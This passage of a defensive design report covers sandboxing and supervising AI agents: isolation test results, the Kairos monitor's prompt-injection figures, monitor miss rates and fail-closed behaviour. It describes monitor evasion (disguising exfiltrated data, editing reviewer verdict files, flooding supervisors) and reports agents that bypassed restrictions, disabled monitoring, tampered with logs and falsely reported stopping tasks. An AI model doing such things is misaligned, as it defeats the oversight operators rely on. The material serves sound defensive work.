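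| Configuration | Sending data to a forbidden server | Exploiting the kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine only | The data left | The attack failed |
| Policy sandbox only | OpenShell blocked it | The change reached another container |
| Both | OpenShell blocked it | The attack failed |

The virtual machine let the data leave because outgoing connections are normal activity and the machine had no rules about which destinations were forbidden. OpenShell had such rules but couldn't protect the kernel it depended on.

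The results illustrate the difference between isolation, which limits what the runtime can reach, and policy, which sets how it may use what it can reach. The firm needs isolation to stop the runtime from editing the supervisor's list of permitted addresses, and a policy that specifies which addresses belong on it.

Red Hat tested only one attack of each kind. Nobody tried to escape from the virtual machine or send data to the permitted server. The test also didn't cover a weakness in the third configuration, where OpenShell and the agent share the virtual machine's kernel. Copy Fail didn't work there because of the way Kata supplies files to the guest. An attacker who gained control of that kernel through a different flaw could still get the data out, so the supervisor belongs outside the agent's virtual machine, as in Airlock.

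Hempel and colleagues make a similar distinction between confinement and authorization. Their system, Kairos, runs an agent in a small virtual machine and places a monitor on the host. It makes three promises about confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

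These guarantees hold for any agent, however hostile, as long as the monitor, host and virtual machine work correctly and no other channel exists. Hempel and colleagues make no similar guarantee about authorization, which means releasing only the effects the user would want.

### What no boundary settles

A runtime can do harm with actions that the supervisor permits. If the firm allows connections to a file-sharing service, the destination check can't distinguish the firm's account from an attacker's account there. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. Ghosh says that Tracekit Box controls which destinations an agent may connect to, but not what the agent sends. The operator can reduce this risk with narrower permissions, such as allowing only one account and certain file types.

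Kairos tries to improve such decisions by delaying them. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Refusing all such scripts would disrupt legitimate work, but this one might be malicious. Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. If the script then tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the connection, and Kairos can use the attempt as evidence to discard the script. Kairos can't delay its decision about a request if the agent needs the response immediately, so it has to decide before sending the request.

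When the policy doesn't settle a case, Kairos refers it to a language model or a person. In AgentDojo, a test that plants hostile instructions in an agent's tasks, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without protection. A stricter version that refused everything the policy didn't cover was about equally secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks. The monitoring itself added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request.

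These results assume that the agent doesn't disguise where its data came from. A hostile runtime could encode accounts.pdf so that Kairos would not recognise the contents. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge that only the confinement guarantees hold against such an agent.

A well-formed message can also be false. The supervisor can check that a request has a valid length and destination, but the runtime may have put the firm's payroll in a file named accounts.pdf or invented the owner's approval. The monitor that ran under CLARE could measure the pole's position itself. A supervisor of tool calls should likewise use evidence from outside the runtime where possible, such as its own copy of the file or an approval the owner sent through another channel.

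Li and colleagues found that some supervisors rely on evidence from the agent they are judging. Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a language model to review an agent's actions, and both reviewers receive text that the agent wrote. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads the agent's reasons for the action, and the reviewer's verdict goes into a file that the agent can change.

Even with reliable evidence, a supervisor can misjudge a request. Governed MCP missed 7 of 37 dangerous calls, or 19%. If each attempt had that chance of success independently, a runtime that could try three times would succeed at least once with a probability of

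1 − (30/37)³ ≈ 47%.

A supervisor that stopped the runtime after the first refusal would keep the figure at 19%. But Governed MCP also blocked 14% of harmless calls. At that rate, an honest agent that made 100 calls a day would trigger about 14 refusals, and each would stop its work.

The operator can limit the harm from such mistakes by setting fixed rules that the model can't override. In Kairos, the language model decides only cases that the policy leaves open, so it can't mistakenly release anything the policy forbids. A person can decide these cases too, but may approve requests without reading them properly. Tracekit Box lets a virtual machine submit up to 30 approval requests a minute, which would leave a person two seconds for each.

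None of the five positions guarantees that the supervisor will keep working. A runtime can flood it with requests, and a crash in the kernel or hypervisor they share stops both. The operator can limit each runtime's requests and reserve a processor core and memory for the supervisor, but must still decide what happens if the supervisor fails.

A supervisor that guards data is safest if it fails closed, refusing every request until it works again. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, including malformed replies and lost connections. Both blocked the action every time, although this took one to three minutes. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a failure of Control Room, the system that gives OpenAI's models permission to produce output, also blocks all requests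 to the models it covers.

Failing closed protects accounts.pdf, but it also lets an attacker stop the firm's work by disabling the supervisor. A machine that becomes dangerous when its commands stop, such as the pendulum under CLARE, needs a backup controller instead.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the task's process kept running, so a supervisor can't rely on a runtime's report that it has stopped its own tasks. The supervisor can stop the runtime more reliably by pausing the guest's virtual processors and, if necessary, resetting its GPU. OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a model because it briefly caches earlier permissions.

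### When a software-only boundary is enough

Anderson wrote that the controls in computers of the time were there to "contain accidents or errors". A software-only boundary still does this well, because such mistakes don't involve a search for kernel flaws. Page tables protect the supervisor's memory if a bug makes the runtime write to the wrong address, and a Landlock rule can stop the model from deleting the wrong directory.

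Even a library can catch mistakes, such as a missing file name or an amount of money with too many zeros, but the operator shouldn't rely on it once the runtime is hostile.

Running the model and its supervisor as separate processes is reasonable when the runtime only loads weights from a trusted source and generates text from text input. Such a runtime needs few system calls and runs no code the model wrote. An attacker who controlled its input would need one flaw to take over the process and usually another to take over the kernel.

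A coding agent that installs packages or reads web pages needs a stronger boundary because it may run an attacker's code during normal work. It may also get around a restriction without being attacked, as the model in Gemini CLI did. That model exploited no kernel flaw, so a Landlock rule covering the whole process would have blocked its write. But some models do exploit software flaws, and Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits of recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

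OpenAI no longer relies on a single boundary for its most capable models, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a combination of sandboxes, virtual machines, network restrictions and monitoring. A small firm can choose a boundary based on what its agent does. Running an accounting agent and its supervisor as separate processes may be enough while the agent only answers questions about the firm's own ledgers. The firm should move the agent to a separate virtual machine before letting it open email attachments or run scripts.
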